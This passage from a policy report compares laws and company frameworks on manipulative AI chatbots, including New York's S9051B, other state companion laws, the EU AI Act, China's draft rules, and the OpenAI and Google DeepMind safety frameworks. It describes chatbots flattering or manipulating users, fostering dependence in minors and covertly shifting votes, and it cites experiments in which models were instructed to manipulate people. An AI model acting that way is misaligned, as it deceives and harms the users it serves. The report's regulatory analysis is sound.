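The clause on opinions seems especially open to this objection. The law covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinion. If a 17-year-old asks which of two essays on the minimum wage argues better, the chatbot could avoid "I prefer the second" and write "The second essay answers the main objection and the first doesn't." This keeps the reasoning, but it may well be more persuasive because it sounds like a fact. Cheng and colleagues found that people who thought a flattering adviser was objective were swayed more.

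Supporters of such laws expect court challenges. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) offers model legislation written to survive constitutional review, partly by reusing language from existing laws and bills. S9051B has a severability clause, so a court could strike down one part, such as the ban on opinions, and leave the rest in force, including the ban on encouraging secrecy.

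### Age checks for adults

S9051B protects minors, but it also changes what adults can use, because an operator may provide the restricted features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. Not asking a user's age is therefore no defence. Until the attorney general issues rules, the operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be under 18. It can use the age data only to determine age and must delete it immediately, unless another law requires keeping it.

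Any such check makes mistakes. If a service had ten million adult users and one million minors, and its check misclassified 3 percent of each group, the service would wrongly restrict 300,000 adults and offer the features to 30,000 minors. The operator would probably not be liable for those 30,000, because the law defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18.

Adults who want a companion chatbot therefore have to give up some privacy, and those who refuse get the version for children. Users of a homework or engineering tool would notice much less, because an operator that drops the features for everyone doesn't need to check anyone's age. CCIA would have preferred to protect only children under 13, the age limit in the federal law on children's online privacy, because a 16-year-old doing research needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old.

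A proposed federal law, the CHATBOT Act, would set the controls on family accounts to maximum protection until a parent relaxed them. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill is vague about how a company would verify that an adult is the child's parent, and that writing one arrangement into law would freeze the design of products that may work very differently from each other.

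### The twelve state companion laws

New York already had a law on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted it among twelve such laws in September, before Hochul signed S9051B. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027.

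All twelve laws require providers to disclose that their chatbots are AI systems and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also protect minors, generally by requiring parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards that keep a child talking. S9051B adds the protections for minors missing from New York's earlier law and goes beyond what most other states require. The earlier law treated unprompted emotional questions as one of the traits that define a companion chatbot, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. S9051B prohibits chatbots from asking minors such questions.

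State laws differ in how they separate companions from other chatbots. Most cover only systems that seem human and sustain a relationship over several interactions, which excludes coding assistants. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover anything that simulates human conversation and then make exceptions, as New York now does. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt some business or other narrow uses. A definition based on relationships is less likely to cover general assistants, but a product can come to meet it as people use it. For example, a student may start using an assistant for algebra and, a few months later, be getting advice on friendships from it.

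The state laws also differ in what they expect of providers. Connecticut forbids offering an AI companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the system "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. On a strict reading, this could rule out a model that normally avoids such interactions but that a determined teenager could prompt into them. Washington requires providers to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Colorado restricts claims to be a doctor, dietitian or lawyer, which limits how a system can present itself without limiting what it knows about medicine or law.

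The usual standard elsewhere is "reasonable measures". California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, uses this standard and requires operators to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A company that tested its system, fixed the faults it found and kept records would have a defence in California. New York's law sets out no such procedure, so the same records might not help there. California's approach is easier to follow, but it may reward companies more for their paperwork than for how they behave.

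### Proving manipulation in Europe, and China's broader draft

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, on people of any age under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

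These conditions protect ordinary persuasion well. If the bridge checker gives an engineer accurate figures and she orders a repair, it has improved her ability to decide. If it gets her to pay for an unnecessary repair by hinting that her licence is at risk, the technique might qualify as manipulative, but a regulator would still have to show that the expense was significant harm.

Europe's threshold of significant harm leaves out a lot of influence that New York's law covers. A chatbot that tells a teenager she was right to shout at her brother may leave her less willing to apologise. The flattery is enough to violate New York's law, but European law requires a link to significant harm, and one unrepaired quarrel probably doesn't qualify.

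Even large-scale influence could be hard to prove. If an assistant's secret persuasion changed 1 percent of its users' votes, as Velez and colleagues estimate, nobody could identify the people affected, and any particular voter would very likely have voted the same way without the assistant. A regulator could try to prove the effect on the whole group with an experiment. In Velez and colleagues' trial, the effect on opinions was only 0.034 standard deviations, so a simple comparison would need about

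2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.034² ≈ 13,600

people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Finding the secret instructions on the company's servers would be far easier. That would establish the purpose, though not the effect or the harm.

Regulators also can't measure manipulation with a single score that applies everywhere. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told models to manipulate participants, for example about investments or dietary supplements. Success in one field didn't predict success in another, and the models were least successful on health. The researchers separately counted how often models tried manipulative tactics, which they did most when explicitly told to. How often a system tries to manipulate people may not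 match how well it succeeds, so a rule based on only one of these measures would miss some dangerous systems.

China's internet regulator relied less on proof of harm in its draft rules on human-like AI, which it published for comment in December 2025. The draft covered systems that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or create dependence. It also required systems to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a person to take over when a user threatened suicide. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. The rule on design goals is easiest to enforce when a company has written its goals down. The two-hour rule is easy to check, but it might do little, given the evidence that brief daily sessions can create attachment.

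| Rule | Whom it protects | What is unlawful | Whether harm matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | Providing any of twelve features | No |
| Connecticut | Minors, for this provision | Offering a companion foreseeably capable of listed interactions | No |
| California, SB 1119 | Children | Failing to take reasonable measures, assess risks or undergo an audit | No |
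| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Manipulation that impairs an informed decision | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The leading AI developers also set their own rules, publishing frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI could not release a model rated above "medium" after safeguards, so in principle a model's persuasiveness alone could have blocked its release.

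In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI states that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails.

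Difficulty of measurement can hardly be the reason, since experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured persuasion. Severity and speed are more plausible reasons. Opinions change gradually, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that most of a conversation's effect faded within months, which suggests that much of the harm can be remedied. Elections are an exception, because a temporary change of opinion on polling day can put a government in office for years.

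For the capabilities it still tracks, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". Persuasion no longer has such a threshold. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead relies on rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI now responds to a breach by acting against a user or an influence operation, and no level of persuasiveness would by itself delay a release.

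Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules, rather than as a core risk. Usage rules allow the company to ban a propagandist's account, but they are less useful when the model itself flatters everyone, because no user is doing anything wrong.

OpenAI returned to the subject in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU rules. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as a category of risk and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It describes tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI believes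 monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

Under the framework's general rule, OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards. But the framework has no tier for manipulation, so it doesn't define when a model's manipulation risk would break that rule. Monitoring activity on the company's servers can reveal a campaign that uses hundreds of accounts, which a test of one conversation can't. However, monitoring starts only after release, and it can't protect people from copies of the model that run on other people's computers.

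### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models with manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse with a threshold, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. King still described the manipulation threshold as exploratory in March 2026.

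Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before its next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead.

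If a model reaches the critical level, Google can release it to the public only after judging, with a supporting safety case, that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google also has to protect the weights adequately or decide that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. The condition on safeguards applies only to outside release, so staff could keep using a highly manipulative model without them. Google may also consider whether competitors already offer similar models with few safeguards when it judges the risk. This is logical for one company, since its own model would add little danger, but if every developer reasons this way, safeguards across the industry fall to the level of the least careful developer.

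This kind of threshold is meant for large-scale misuse. It would probably not cover an AI companion that makes lonely users dependent one at a time, the problem the state laws address. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. If Google decided that a model was just below the critical level, outsiders would have little basis for disputing that decision.

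### Few rules on what a model may learn

Nearly all these rules govern what a system does once people are using it. S9051B restricts outputs and the use of what users confided earlier, the other state laws require disclosures and safeguards, and the EU's ban covers techniques and their effects. None has anything like Skladany's proposed ban on psychology research in training data. The Chinese draft came closest. It would have required training data to fit "socialist core values" and barred providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent. But those provisions concern ideology and privacy, and would have left research on human weaknesses in the training data.

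Under New York's law, a court could order an operator to destroy a model if the operator obtained children's data unlawfully and trained the model on it. That penalty would give developers a reason to keep such data out of training, even though the law doesn't list forbidden training material.

An operator can therefore comply while using a model that has detailed information about loss aversion and attachment, provided the model doesn't use it in the prohibited ways. This keeps much of the model's usefulness. For example, it can still explain to a 15-year-old how a game's daily rewards are designed to bring her back. A rule about use is also easier to enforce, because an investigator can test a chatbot by talking to it, whereas checking what it was trained on would require access to data that companies rarely describe in detail.
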